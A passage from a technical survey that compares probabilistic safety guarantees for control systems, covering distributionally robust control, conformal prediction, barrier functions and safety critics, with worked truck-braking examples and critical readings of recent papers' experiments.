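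*Distributionally Robust Control Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Safety and Reach-Avoid Specifications* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a simulated room heater. The heater had to bring the room from about 23.7 °C to between 24.4 and 24.6 °C within 12 steps, while keeping it between 23 and 26 °C. At each step, a random disturbance changed the temperature by up to 0.12 °C. The program that designed the controller had only 1 to 40 samples of this disturbance. A trial counted as a success if the resulting controller had at least a 90 per cent chance of meeting these requirements from every starting temperature.

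| Samples | Radius (°C) | Successful trials, robust | Successful trials, non-robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 99% | 54% |
| 5 | 0.05 | 100% | 66% |
| 10 | 0.025 | 99% | 68% |
| 20 | 0.01 | 100% | 74% |
| 40 | 0.005 | 100% | 86% |

Because the disturbance was uniformly distributed, we can calculate the average order-1 distance between a set of N samples and the true distribution. It is about 0.075/√N, or 0.012 °C for 40 samples, which is more than twice the radius used in the experiment. In most trials with 20 or 40 samples, the true distribution was therefore outside the ambiguity set and the theorem didn't apply. The robust controllers still succeeded, probably because a little extra caution was enough to correct for an unlucky sample. Their success is good evidence that the method is useful for designing controllers, but it isn't evidence for the certificate.

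For a controller already fixed, an ambiguity set can be a poor way to use test data. The truck's 1,000 clean stops directly bound its failure probability at 0.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. If the stopping distances are spread evenly between 5 and 20 metres, the samples are about 15 centimetres from the real distribution on average, so a Wasserstein ball of that radius gives a bound of about 3 per cent. The looser bound may be worth accepting because, if the ball contains the real distribution, its bounds hold for every plan at once, and an optimiser can search freely among them. The ball can also cover conditions that differ from the tests.

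### Samples from the wrong conditions

The radius formula covers only sampling error. As with uncertainty sets, collecting more data under the wrong conditions shrinks the radius without bringing the estimated distribution any closer to the real one. Testing on held-out data from the same conditions won't reveal the problem.

With order-1 Wasserstein distance, the guarantee weakens gradually when the real distribution is outside the ball. Let d be its distance from P̂, with d larger than r. The mixture from the previous section, which gives the real distribution a weight of r/d and P̂ the rest, also belongs to this ball. Its failure probability is therefore within the limit, and it is at least r/d times the real one. Hence

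real failure probability ≤ (d/r) × limit.

If the certificate guarantees a failure probability of at most 1 per cent within a radius of 5 centimetres, and ice moves the real distribution 30 centimetres from the centre, the real failure probability is at most 6 per cent. The same argument works for total variation.

It fails for order ∞, because that distance depends on the farthest any probability moves, however small the share. The certificate may therefore give no guarantee for a distribution just outside its radius. If every test ended exactly 5 metres from danger, a radius of 4.9 metres would allow no failures, but an error of 5.1 metres could make every test fail.

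### A filter that counts near misses

*Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (Cherenson, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses order ∞ in a safety filter that runs in real time. The filter has two controllers, a fast one with no safety guarantee and a cautious backup. At every step, it calculates how long the vehicle can keep using the fast controller before it must switch to the backup.

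1. For each candidate switching time, the filter simulates many runs with noise drawn from the nominal distribution. Each run uses the fast controller until that time and the backup afterwards.
2. For each run, it records the smallest margin to danger, H.
3. It counts a run as a failure if H ≤ Lr, where r is the radius and L is the most that H can change when the noise changes by one unit.
4. It turns the number of failures into an upper confidence bound on the failure probability, and accepts the switching time if the bound is low enough.
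5. It picks the latest accepted time. If it accepts none, it keeps the time from the previous step.

Counting near misses accounts for every distribution in the ambiguity set. If the real noise distribution is within r of the nominal one, we can pair every real noise sequence with a nominal one at most r away. When a real run ends in danger, the nominal run paired with it has a margin of at most Lr, so the filter counts it as a near miss. The real failure probability therefore can't exceed the probability of a near miss under the nominal distribution. This is equivalent to adding a robustness margin of Lr to the safety condition.

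In the first test, a Dubins vehicle, a simple model of a vehicle that steers but can't stop, had to get past two obstacles to reach a goal. The filter kept it safe in 96 per cent of 25 runs, compared with 4 to 28 per cent for four existing methods. The vehicle took 7.5 seconds on average to reach the goal, about a second longer than without distributional robustness. The comparison is somewhat unfavourable to two of the other methods, because it counted runs as unsafe when their solvers found no solution.

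In the second test, a simulated Formula 1 car drove half laps of the Barcelona circuit. The nominal noise model left out errors in the car's perception of the track edge and ignored the history of its control inputs. The car finished safely in 92 per cent of 50 runs with the filter and 76 per cent without it. The filter reduced the car's average speed by less than 2 per cent. When the noise model was exactly right, the filter made little difference (94 against 92 per cent).

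In the third, a simulated F-16 fighter jet flew low through a narrow canyon. The filter raised the share of safe flights, out of 50, from 40 to 88 per cent and reduced the average speed from 200 to 194 m/s.

These are large improvements, but the car and jet experiments don't test the theorem. The theorem assumes a backup controller that provably keeps the vehicle safe, and Cherenson and colleagues designed the backups for both vehicles by hand and didn't verify them. They also estimated the car's L from 100 recorded laps. The jet crashed in 12 per cent of flights, although the filter's limit was 5 per cent.

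The Dubins vehicle had a suitable backup. In a separate test of single decisions, the chosen switching time met the failure limit in 94 to 100 per cent of trials, above the theorem's minimum of 90 per cent.

### How the error spreads over many steps

The failure limit applies to each decision, so the risk over a whole run can exceed it. The filter makes a new decision at every step and can postpone the switch each time, which exposes the vehicle to further risk. When Cherenson and colleagues varied the limit, the vehicle was safe in 88 per cent of runs with a limit of 5 per cent, 80 per cent with a limit of 10 per cent, and 12 per cent (3 of 25) with a limit of 50 per cent. If the 50 per cent limit applied to whole runs, the probability of 3 or fewer safe runs in 25 would be below 1 in 10,000.

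Cherenson and colleagues note that lowering the limit over time would give a guarantee for the whole run but make the filter more cautious. The added caution can be large. The average run lasts about 150 steps, and dividing a total risk of 10 per cent equally among them leaves 0.067 per cent per step. Showing that the failure probability is this low takes about 4,500 simulations without a failure for each switching time, and their filter used 1,000. Even with a limit of 1 per cent, the vehicle never left the backup controller. Half of that limit was reserved for failures of the backup, so the filter had to show a failure probability below 0.5 per cent. After correcting for 50 candidate times, 1,000 simulations without a failure could only show that the probability was below 0.85 per cent.

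The choice of distance also affects how errors accumulate. Suppose the distribution of w is wrong by at most r per step in Wasserstein distance, and an error in w changes the next state by the same amount. Suppose also that the controlled system multiplies any existing difference between two states by at most a. If Dₜ is the distance between the real and predicted state distributions after t steps, then

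Dₜ₊₁ ≤ aDₜ + r, and so Dₜ ≤ r(1 + a + a² + … + aᵗ⁻¹).

With r = 1 centimetre and a = 0.9, the distance never exceeds 10 centimetres, by the same calculation as for the barrier floor. With a = 1, it can reach 10 metres after 1,000 steps, and with a = 1.1, it can exceed a kilometre after 100 steps. The general bound for total variation does not depend on a, and it weakens with every step however well the controller corrects errors.

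However, a bounded order-1 distance doesn't bound the risk of a whole journey. If D is always at most 10 centimetres and the predicted states are always at least 5 metres from danger, the probability of being in danger at any one step is at most 2 per cent. A different 2 per cent of journeys could fail at each step, so after 50 steps all of them could have failed. This can't happen if the order-∞ distance is at most 10 centimetres, because every real journey stays within 10 centimetres of a predicted one.

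Chen and colleagues get a guarantee for the whole horizon by letting an adversary choose a new distribution for w at every step, and computing the best response backwards from the last step. They say that requiring the adversary to keep the same distribution throughout would be less conservative but intractable. Their method still becomes exponentially slower as the number of state variables grows, so they also propose a kind of barrier certificate for random systems. It is a function v that is at most 1 in the safe set and at most 0 outside it. In their example, the expected value of v falls by at most 0.0015 per step under every distribution in the ambiguity set. Since v never exceeds the indicator of safety (1 for safe and 0 for unsafe), the probability of staying safe for T steps is at least

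v(starting state) − 0.0015T.

The starting value is at least 0.96, which gives a bound of 0.90 after 40 steps, but the bound falls to zero after 640. The system has one state variable, and the set is built around only five samples. In 10,000 simulated runs, the controller stayed safe 99.3 per cent of the time with a radius of 0.1 and 91.8 per cent with a radius of 0.01.

### Keeping the real distribution close

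So far the radius has come from samples or from an assumption. Samples are hard to get for the distribution of a robot's own state. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Adaptive Covariance Steering*, Gahlawat, Khatana and colleagues (2025) observe that a controller sees only one state at each moment, a single sample from a distribution that keeps changing.

*Distributionally Robust Planning with L1 Adaptive Control* (Hakobyan, Nazarians and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem by controlling the distance instead of estimating it. The robot has a planner and a low-level controller. Every millisecond, the controller compares the measured state with a prediction, attributes the difference to an unknown force, and adjusts its commands to cancel a smoothed estimate of that force. Under the paper's assumptions about the unknown forces, this keeps the Wasserstein distance between the real and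 nominal state distributions below a known constant at all times.

The planner adds this constant to a second radius, for the obstacles, which it calculates from sensor samples. It then looks for a path whose collision probability is at most 5 per cent under every distribution in the combined set. For order 2, the squared distance to a collision, averaged over the closest 5 per cent of nominal scenarios, must therefore be at least r²/0.05. If all those scenarios are equally close, the robot must keep a distance of about 4.5r, which agrees with the (r/m)² bound above.

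The simulations had a robot follow four different paths among moving obstacles, with 100 runs per path. All versions used the same robust planner. A run could fail because the robot collided, the planner found no path, or the computation broke down numerically.

| Path | Failures, correct model | Failures, wrong model, no adaptation | Failures, wrong model, with adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure of eight | 0% | 24% | 0% |
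| Circle | 0% | 86% | 0% |
| Lissajous curve | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| Spiral | 2% | 44% | 1% |

A planner that was robust to uncertain obstacles gave little protection when the dynamics model was wrong. The adaptive controller restored nearly all of the lost safety by making the robot behave like its model.

The experiment is better evidence for the controller than for the exact certificate. Hakobyan and colleagues started from the certified radius but then tuned it for performance, so the theorem covers the tested robots only if the final radius was still large enough. The planner also approximated the nominal distribution with 40 scenarios, so the closest 5 per cent consisted of only two. The guarantee applies separately to each planning step at which the planner finds a path, so a 5 per cent risk per step can add up to 100 per cent over 20 steps.

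The bound on the distance also assumes that the unknown forces act through the same channels as the robot's commands, so that a command can cancel them, and that they don't change too abruptly with the state. It also requires commands to take effect immediately, so it doesn't cover the truck's brake delay. The planner assumes that the obstacles don't react to the robot. This is reasonable for a drifting buoy, but a driver who sees the robot coming may brake or swerve, and samples recorded before the robot arrived won't show that.

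## Can a certificate do without a model?

Every guarantee so far starts from a nominal model and specifies how far reality may differ from it. Researchers describe three kinds of method as "model-free", and each replaces the model with a different assumption.

- A statistical test runs the finished controller many times and draws a conclusion about the next run. It assumes that the test runs are representative of deployment.
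- A data-driven barrier function satisfies the barrier condition at recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. To extend the condition to the states in between, engineers usually assume a known Lipschitz constant, which limits how much a quantity can change between nearby states.
- A safety critic is a neural network that learns by reinforcement learning to estimate the probability of staying safe. It needs data from every part of the state space that the system may reach, and it certifies nothing until somebody checks it.

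### Counting runs

If a controller fails with probability p in each independent run, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the real failure probability is below p, a tester needs this chance to be at most 0.05, so n must be about 3/p.

Showing with 95% confidence that a controller fails in fewer than 1 in 100 runs takes 299 runs without a failure. For a limit of 1 in a million, it takes about 3 million runs, or nine and a half years of continuous driving if each run lasts 100 seconds. A single failure raises that requirement to about 4.7 million. Changing the controller restarts the count, because the earlier runs tested the old one.

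In return, the test needs no equations and no Markov assumption. Unmeasured variables, such as battery voltage or ice on the road, affect the test runs in the same way as they will affect deployment, provided that the conditions are the same.

### Split conformal prediction with 99 runs

Conformal prediction is a more flexible test, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed in the early 2000s. Instead of counting failures, it turns a model's past errors into a limit on its next error. The most common version, split conformal prediction, calibrates the model on data that played no part in its training. With 99 calibration runs and an error level of 5 per cent, it works like this:

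1. Fix the controller and the prediction model.
2. Run the system 99 times. Give each run a score, such as the largest amount by which h fell short of its prediction in any step.
3. Sort the scores and take number ⌈0.95 × (99 + 1)⌉ = 95, counting from the smallest. Suppose it is 2 centimetres.
4. Predict that the next run's score will be at most 2 centimetres.

The proof assumes that the 100 runs, including the next one, are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely. The next run's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The prediction is correct if the score is among the lowest 95, which has a probability of 95 per cent (or slightly more with ties). This holds however bad the model is, although a bad model gives a large threshold.

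Each score covers a whole run, so the 5 per cent does too, even if the run has 1,000 steps. The score doesn't have to involve a model. If the score is the lowest value of h in the run with the sign reversed, a threshold below zero means that at most 4 of the 99 runs failed, and the next run will fail with a probability of at most 5 per cent.

These probabilities are averages over both the next run and the 99 calibration runs. Once the calibration runs are fixed, the real coverage (the probability that the prediction is correct) may be higher or lower than 95 per cent. Hsu and Tsukamoto (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control*, give its distribution, which here is a beta distribution with parameters 95 and 5 and a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. About 44 per cent of calibration sets give coverage below 95 per cent, and 2.5 per cent give coverage below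 90 per cent. An engineer who wants to be 95 per cent confident of at least 95 per cent coverage needs to use the 98th score instead of the 95th.

The guarantee also averages over starting conditions. If 5 per cent of runs start on ice and the prediction fails in all of those, but never on dry roads, the promised 95 per cent coverage still holds.

Rare events require many runs here too. For an error level δ, the method needs at least (1 − δ)/δ calibration runs for a finite threshold. That is 19 runs for 5 per cent and 999,999 for one in a million. The second figure is lower than 3 million only because the guarantee is weaker. With 999,999 runs, there is still a 37 per cent chance that the calibration set leaves the real error rate above one in a million.

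### A conformal robustness margin

Hsu and Tsukamoto turn the conformal threshold into a robustness margin. They fit a model to data and score each run by the model's largest error in predicting the state's rate of change. They multiply the threshold by the steepness of h and add the result to the barrier condition. If the next run's error stays within the threshold, the system provably stays safe, so the probability of safety is at least the coverage. They do the same for Lyapunov functions.

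They tested this on four simulated systems. The last column gives the threshold from one calibration set, in units that differ between systems.

| System | Property | Horizon | Error level | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | stability | 5 s | 10% | 0.196 |
| Cruise control | safety | 5 s | 5% | 0.102 |
| Dubins car | safety | 10 s | 10% | 0.554 |
| Pole on a cart | stability | 5 s | 5% | 0.144 |

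In all four, the controllers with the margin met the requirement and those without it did not. For example, the Dubins car avoided an obstacle only when its controller had the margin.

The margin can be small. In the cruise control example, h is the gap minus one second's travel, its steepness is √2, and the barrier condition corrects at a rate of 2 per second. The margin therefore moves the boundary of the safe set by √2 × 0.102/2, or about 7 centimetres, by the floor calculation from the third section. The Dubins car's model was much worse, with a threshold of more than half the car's speed of 1 m/s.

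Not all of the tests are large enough to confirm the guaranteed probabilities. Thirty runs without a failure, as in the cruise control test, show with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure probability is below 9.5 per cent, while the guarantee was 5 per cent. The pole on a cart had 100 runs, enough to support its 5 per cent guarantee. Two of the four systems used neural networks as certificates, which may not satisfy the condition everywhere. Hsu and Tsukamoto show how to bound the effect of the remaining violations with a second calibration set, but the resulting lower bound on h may be below zero.

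### Conformal reachability

Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, train a controller and a model together and then check them with conformal prediction. They use 1,000 calibration runs to find how far the real state may be from the predicted one at each step. This gives a tube around every predicted path. They then draw N = 2,000 new starting states and count the number V whose tubes contain no unsafe state. The certified probability of staying safe is

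(V/N − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))) × (1 − α) × (1 − δ)

where α = 0.1 is the error level of the tubes, δ = 0.05 is the accepted chance of an unlucky sample, and the square root allows for sampling error.

The experiments compared the new method with five others in seven simulated settings. For balancing a pole on a cart, none of the others had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps, while the new method kept a high certified probability for at least 50. For drones, two of the other methods did as well over long horizons, but only because their drones had learned to stay almost still.

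However, "high" here means at most about 83 per cent, which is what the formula gives (0.970 × 0.9 × 0.95) if all 2,000 starting states pass. The formula also assumes that the tubes have 90 per cent coverage from each starting state, whereas conformal prediction guarantees this only on average. Subtracting the three allowances for error (3, 10 and 5 per cent) from 100 per cent avoids that assumption and still gives 82 per cent if every state passes. The difference between the two results grows when fewer states pass.

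As with ambiguity sets, counting failures gives a much stronger result for a fixed controller than the tubes do. If none of the 1,000 calibration runs failed, the failure probability is at most 0.3 per cent. The tubes are more useful during training, because they show which starting states may lead to danger and how to change the controller.

### Barrier functions from recorded transitions

A barrier function has to satisfy its condition at infinitely many states, but a dataset contains only finitely many. Samari and colleagues describe three main ways to handle this problem, which rely on random sampling, Lipschitz continuity or a known structure of the system.

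The scenario approach treats the states as random. The engineer draws N independent states, records what the system does next in each, and looks for a barrier function that satisfies the condition at all of them. If the function has d adjustable coefficients and the conditions are convex in them, as they are for a polynomial with a fixed controller, a standard rule says that

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d)

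samples are enough. With confidence 1 − β, the condition then fails at no more than a share ε of all states, weighted by how likely they were to be drawn. For 20 coefficients, ε = 0.01 and β = 0.01, this takes about 4,900 samples. The coefficients matter because a function with more of them can fit the samples more closely without being right elsewhere.

Neural networks don't meet the convexity requirement, so engineers test them on fresh states after training. Binny, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Stable Neural Network Dynamical Systems for Robot Motion Planning*, do this for robot arms that learn movements from demonstrations. They train three networks together, one each for the motion, a Lyapunov function and a barrier function. They repeatedly search for states that violate the conditions and add these to the training data. When they find no more, they draw a new sample for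 the final check. They report at least 99 per cent confidence that at least 99 per cent of states satisfy the conditions. A sample of 459 states with no violations is enough to support this claim.

A condition that holds at 99 per cent of states doesn't guarantee that 99 per cent of runs are safe. In the two-dimensional experiments, the workspace is a square with sides of length 2, so a strip 0.02 wide running from one side to the other covers 1 per cent of its area. If the condition fails on such a strip along the boundary of the safe set, every run that reaches the boundary there may leave the set. If a run is at most C times as likely as a sampled state to be in the violating region at each step, the chance that it ever enters that region in H steps can be as high as HCε. With C = 1 and ε = 0.01, this bound reaches 1 at 100 steps and is useless from then on.

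Binny and colleagues also check the conditions against the learned motion, which is the plan for the arm. A separate controller makes the arm follow the plan, and the guarantee doesn't cover that controller's errors.

The Lipschitz approach can cover every state. Suppose the slack in the barrier condition changes by at most 2 per unit of distance. If the condition holds with a slack of 0.1 at one state, it must also hold at every state within 0.05. The engineer therefore places samples on a grid so that every state is within 0.05 of a sample. For a deterministic system, the resulting certificate has no probability of error.

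But the grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. If distance means the largest difference in any one variable, and each variable ranges over an interval of length 1, the grid needs 10 values of each variable. A truck with three state variables and one action needs 10,000 samples, and a drone with 12 state variables and four actions needs 10¹⁶.

The Lipschitz constant must also be known. The largest change observed between samples can only underestimate it. If the real constant in the example were 4 instead of 2, the condition could fail by 0.1 between two samples that both passed.

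Samari and colleagues note that the scenario and Lipschitz approaches are mainly suited to simulators, because a real machine can't easily be started from thousands of chosen states. But a simulator is itself a model, so a certificate built from simulated transitions is wrong wherever the simulator's equations are wrong, even though it never uses them directly. Methods that assume a known structure, such as linear equations, can often avoid this because they need only a single varied recording of the real system, but they then rely on the assumed structure in place of a model.

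### Safety critics

A perfect safety critic could serve as a certificate. Jing and Nakahira (2025), in *Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics*, show how. Let Q(x, u) be the probability of staying safe until the end of the episode if the system takes action u in state x and follows a fixed reference policy afterwards. Let V(x) be the average of Q over the actions that the reference policy might take. A filter allows only actions with

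Q(x, u) ≥ V(x).

At least one action always qualifies, because the best action can't be below the average. The expected value of V then never falls from one step to the next, so the system stays safe with probability at least V(x₀), the value of V at the start.

If a learned critic's estimates of Q are all within η of the true values, the filter may accept an action whose true value is up to 2η below V(x). Over H steps, the guarantee falls by up to 2Hη, which is 20 percentage points when η = 0.0001 and H = 1,000.

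Reinforcement learning doesn't usually provide a value for η. The critic may be accurate in states that were common in training but badly wrong in rare ones, which often include near-failures. RESPO, one of the methods Ma and colleagues compared, learns the probability of a violation this way, and it was among those without a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps on the cart. Its controller may still have been safe, but the critic's estimate couldn't establish that without a separate check.

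### When deployment differs from calibration

Correia and Louizos (2025) show in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* that coverage falls by at most the total variation distance between the calibration and deployment distributions. Coverage is the probability that the next score is below the threshold, and the probability of any one event differs between two distributions by at most that distance. If the distance is 0.1, coverage of 95 per cent can fall as low as 85 per cent.

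For whole runs, this distance can grow with every step, following the compounding formula in the second section. A difference of 0.001 per step over 1,000 steps can reduce coverage from 95 to 32 per cent. Conformal prediction does not need an accurate model, but it still requires the system to behave as it did during calibration.

The actual loss of coverage may be much smaller, because only the distribution of the scores matters. If the deployment roads differ but the braking errors are the same, coverage doesn't change. For this reason, *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) proves a bound that depends only on the scores. The loss can also be large in practice. In the paper's example of Australian electricity data, the coverage of standard conformal prediction fell far below its 90 per cent target for a long period.

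The engineer can cause the same problem by changing the controller. In the delayed-brake example, the error grows in proportion to the commanded braking. Suppose the commands in the calibration runs are 2 m/s², so the largest error is 0.36 metres per step. The engineer adds a margin of 0.36 metres, and the filter has to command another 2 m/s² to satisfy it. The truck delivers none of the 4 m/s² in time either, so the error is now 0.72 metres, twice the margin that was correct for the old controller.

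Hsu and Tsukamoto's theorem is vulnerable to this problem because they choose the controller after computing the threshold. They allow the calibration runs to use different controllers and assume that the scores remain exchangeable with the final controller's. If the scores aren't exchangeable, the theorem doesn't guarantee the stated probability. Ma and colleagues' check avoids the problem because it applies to a fixed controller. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) point out more generally that prediction sets with valid coverage for any fixed policy lose their guarantee when someone uses them to choose the policy.

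### Reweighting old data

One repair gives more weight to calibration data that resemble deployment data. The correct weight is the probability of the data in deployment divided by their probability in calibration. This ratio is usually unknown, but if only the controller changes, the environment's probabilities cancel and the engineer can calculate the rest from the old and new controllers.

Prinster and colleagues use this to improve on a policy known to be safe. They limit how much more often the new policy may take any action than the safe one does. They start with a strict limit and relax it as long as the risk estimated from the reweighted data, with a correction for the small sample, stays acceptable. The guarantee assumes the environment itself doesn't change. Their experiments cover answering medical questions, choosing which new data to collect, and designing biological molecules.

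Long control runs are harder because the ratios multiply. Suppose the old controller brakes with probability 0.5 in some situation and the new one with probability 0.55. One braking step has a ratio of 1.1, but 50 such steps have a ratio of about 117. A few runs can then dominate the estimate. Most safety filters are also deterministic, so a recorded run has zero weight unless it contains exactly the actions the new filter would take.

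Barber and colleagues use weights fixed in advance, such as 0.99 for the last run, 0.99² for the one before, and so on. This doesn't require a known ratio, and coverage is still exact if nothing has changed. Suppose the runs are independent and the distribution drifts by at most 0.0001 in total variation per run. Their bound on the lost coverage is then 10 percentage points with 1,000 equally weighted runs, and about 2 with the weights above. However, these weights add up to only about 100, including a weight of 1 for the next run, so the threshold becomes infinite for any error level below 1 per cent, which limits the method's ability to certify rare events.

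Correia and Louizos learn the weights from new data by minimising a bound based on the Wasserstein distance between scores, which is easier to estimate than total variation. Their method is designed for classification, and their bound limits only the average loss of coverage over all error levels from 0 to 100 per cent. With an average loss of 1 percentage point, coverage could still fall by 20 points at a twentieth of the levels, including the one the engineer has chosen.

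### Guarding against a worst case

An engineer can also choose a threshold that allows for every distribution shift up to a given size. If the total variation distance between the calibration and deployment distributions is at most 0.03, a threshold with 98 per cent coverage in calibration still has at least 95 per cent in deployment. With 99 calibration runs, this means using the 98th smallest score instead of the 95th. If the distance can be as large as 0.05, the calibration coverage would have to be 100 per cent, so the threshold is infinite. The distance must be smaller than the accepted error rate, so a claim about one-in-a-million events can only allow for a distance below one in a million.

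A Wasserstein radius of order ∞ instead limits how far each score can move, so the engineer adds that amount to the threshold, much as Cherenson and colleagues' filter counts near misses. In both cases the engineer needs a radius, which the calibration data can't supply because they were collected before the shift. So the engineer again needs the ambiguity set of the previous section, and with it a model of how the world may change.

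### Adapting while the system runs

Adaptive conformal inference corrects the error level after every step. Let aₖ be the level at step k and let eₖ be 1 if the prediction was wrong and 0 if it was right. With a target of 5 per cent and a step size of 0.01, the rule is

aₖ₊₁ = aₖ + 0.01(0.05 − eₖ).

A wrong prediction lowers the level by 0.0095, which makes the next prediction region larger. A correct one raises it by 0.0005. If the level falls to zero or below, the region includes every possible outcome, so the next prediction can't be wrong. The share of wrong predictions therefore approaches 5 per cent, whatever the data are.

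This promise does not restrict when the errors occur. If 950 correct predictions are followed by 50 wrong ones in a row, the share of errors is exactly 5 per cent. At ten steps per second, the truck would have wrong predictions for five seconds, long enough to crash. The e-value tests in the third section address this by certifying the risk at particular times. A very large prediction region solves the statistical problem, but a safety filter may still have no action that is safe for every outcome in the region.

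Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, criticise the standard rule because it responds the same way to a near miss as to a catastrophe. They replace eₖ with eₖ(1 + bcₖ), where b is constant and the cost cₖ measures the severity of a safety violation from 0 to 1. With b = 9, the worst violation lowers the level about ten times as much as a harmless error. They prove long-run bounds on both the frequency and the average cost of violations. In experiments, their controllers had much lower costs and fewer violations than controllers using the standard rule. But the correction comes only after a violation, which is too late if the first one destroys the vehicle.

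### Variables that the data can't identify

A larger dataset may not help if the people who produced it had information that the controller lacks. Jing and Nakahira give an abstract example, which we can read as a truck on a road that is icy half the time. The recorded driver sees the ice, but no sensor detects it. On a dry road the driver holds speed or brakes with equal probability, and on ice always brakes. The table gives the probability that the next state is safe.

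| Action | Dry road | Icy road | In the recorded data | For a controller that can't see ice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 100% | 10% | 100% | 55% |
| Brake | 90% | 100% | 96.7% | 95% |

In the data, holding speed is always safe, because the driver did it only on dry roads. A controller that relies on the data will therefore hold speed and be safe only 55 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent if it braked.

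The driver held speed in a quarter of all cases, and even unlimited recordings would not show what would have happened in the other three quarters if the driver had held speed. Without further assumptions, the recordings are consistent with any probability of safety between 25 and 100 per cent. An uncertainty set or a conformal threshold built from these transitions would have the same flaw. Test runs of the new controller would have to expose the truck to the danger to reveal the problem.

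Jing and Nakahira also simulated a car that had to obey a changing speed limit for ten steps on a road of unknown slipperiness. The target was a safety probability of at least 80 per cent. A filter that satisfied a barrier condition based on the recorded data missed this target, while a filter based on a safety critic met it. The critic-based filter had the advantage of an unbiased critic supplied by the simulation, so the test doesn't show how well one could learn the critic from the recordings.

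Learning it requires causal assumptions. One option is to record an intermediate variable through which the action has its whole effect on the next state, and which the hidden variable doesn't influence directly. Jing and Nakahira also assume that the current observed state contains everything the past can reveal about the hidden variable. The ice patches in the first section violate this assumption, because a truck that has just skidded is probably still on ice, even if its gap and speed look normal.

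## Which guarantee loses least under the same model error?

The guarantees are easiest to compare on one system with one error. The machine from the second section has to run for 1,000 steps and fails with probability 0.00001 per step in its nominal model. If its real failure probability is higher by 0.001 per step, about 64 per cent of runs end in failure. The table gives the risk an engineer would certify with each method.

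| Method | Certified risk over 1,000 steps | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal model, no margin | 1% | No |
| Robust Markov decision process, radius 0.0001 | 10.4% | No |
| Robust Markov decision process, radius 0.001 | 64% | Yes, but useless |
| 1,000 test runs before the shift | about 1% (at most 1.7% with 95% confidence) | No |
| 1,000 test runs after the shift | about 64% (at most 66% with 95% confidence) | Yes |

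The results differ because the engineer knows different things in each row. If every method is given the true size of the error, their bounds nearly agree. Adding the largest possible loss from the overlap formula, 63.2 points, to the nominal 1 per cent gives 64 per cent. A Kullback–Leibler ball just large enough to include the real machine has a radius of about 0.0037, and its worst case is also 64 per cent. For the old test runs, coverage falls by at most the total variation distance, which raises the bound from 1.7 to 65 per cent. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) also proves a version of this rule for a fixed calibration set.

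No true certificate could give less than 64 per cent, since that is the real risk.

Running tests after the shift is the only method in the table that needs no advance knowledge of the error. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) certifies a controller this way, using runs that start from the deployment distribution. If k of N runs fail, it models the probability of safety as a beta distribution with parameters N − k and k + 1. With 636 failures in 1,000 runs, that probability is between about 33 and 39 per cent. A shift this large is quick to discover, because the chance that three runs in a row succeed is only 5 per cent, but discovering it this way requires letting machines fail.

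### Why a barrier margin isn't in the table

Converting between a barrier margin, which is a distance, and the machine's error, which is a probability, requires a noise model. This model gives the size and frequency of the disturbances and whether they tend to occur together.

Suppose the truck's filter has γ = 0.1 and a margin of 4.3 centimetres. The engineer assumes that independent bell-curve noise changes h by a standard deviation of 1 centimetre per step, but the real figure is 1.4 centimetres. The chance that the noise uses up the whole margin in one step then rises from about 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000. These are roughly the machine's two failure rates, but here using up the margin is almost harmless. Even if the filter always lets the truck come as close as the condition permits, h settles at around 4.3/0.1 = 43 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 3.2 centimetres. It would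 have to fall by 13 standard deviations to leave the safe set.

Suppose the noise model is right, except that one step in a thousand brings a 5-metre jolt. Each jolt throws the truck out of its safe set, and 63 per cent of 1,000-step runs contain at least one.

In total variation, the first error is about 0.16 per step and the second is 0.001. The harmless error is therefore about 160 times larger than the dangerous one, so total variation alone can't show how much protection a barrier margin provides.

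### The guarantees side by side

The next table compares the guarantees in general. H is the number of steps, d is the distance between the real and nominal distributions, and r is the radius.

| Guarantee | Assumption | Measure of error | Loss as error and horizon grow | Past the radius | Is a breach visible in operation? | Cost in caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability bound, no margin | The model is exact | Total variation per step, ε | Up to 1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ, or about Hε while that is small | It has no radius | Only through failures | None |
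| Barrier with a margin | The error per step has a known bound, and the filter always has a suitable action | Metres of h per step | The floor falls by the uncovered error divided by γ, whatever the horizon | The floor sinks gradually if the error stays bounded | Usually soon, by comparing predicted and measured h | Extra distance from danger |
| Robust Markov decision process | The real kernel is in the uncertainty set | Often total variation or probability intervals | None inside the set; outside it, the excess compounds as in the first row | The guarantee weakens gradually, but often fast | Through failures, or after many recorded transitions | A higher certified risk and sometimes a worse policy |
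| Distributionally robust optimisation | The equations are right, and the real distribution is in the ambiguity set | Metres or probability, depending on the distance | None inside the set; risk limits for single steps add up over the horizon | For order-1 Wasserstein, the risk limit grows by a factor of d/r; for order ∞, it can lapse at once | Yes, if sensors record the disturbance often enough | Extra distance or lower speed |
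| Test runs before the shift | Deployment resembles the tests | Total variation between whole runs | Up to that distance, which can compound with H | It has no radius unless the engineer adds one | Only by scoring new runs | Only the allowance for sampling error |
| Test runs after the shift | Conditions don't change again | None needed | None until the next change | It has no radius | Yes, during the tests | The test runs, some of which fail |

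When errors are bounded and the controller can measure and correct their effects, the barrier certificate loses least, and its advantage grows with the horizon. But against rare, irreversible failures that come without warning, no method has a clear advantage over another that uses the same information.

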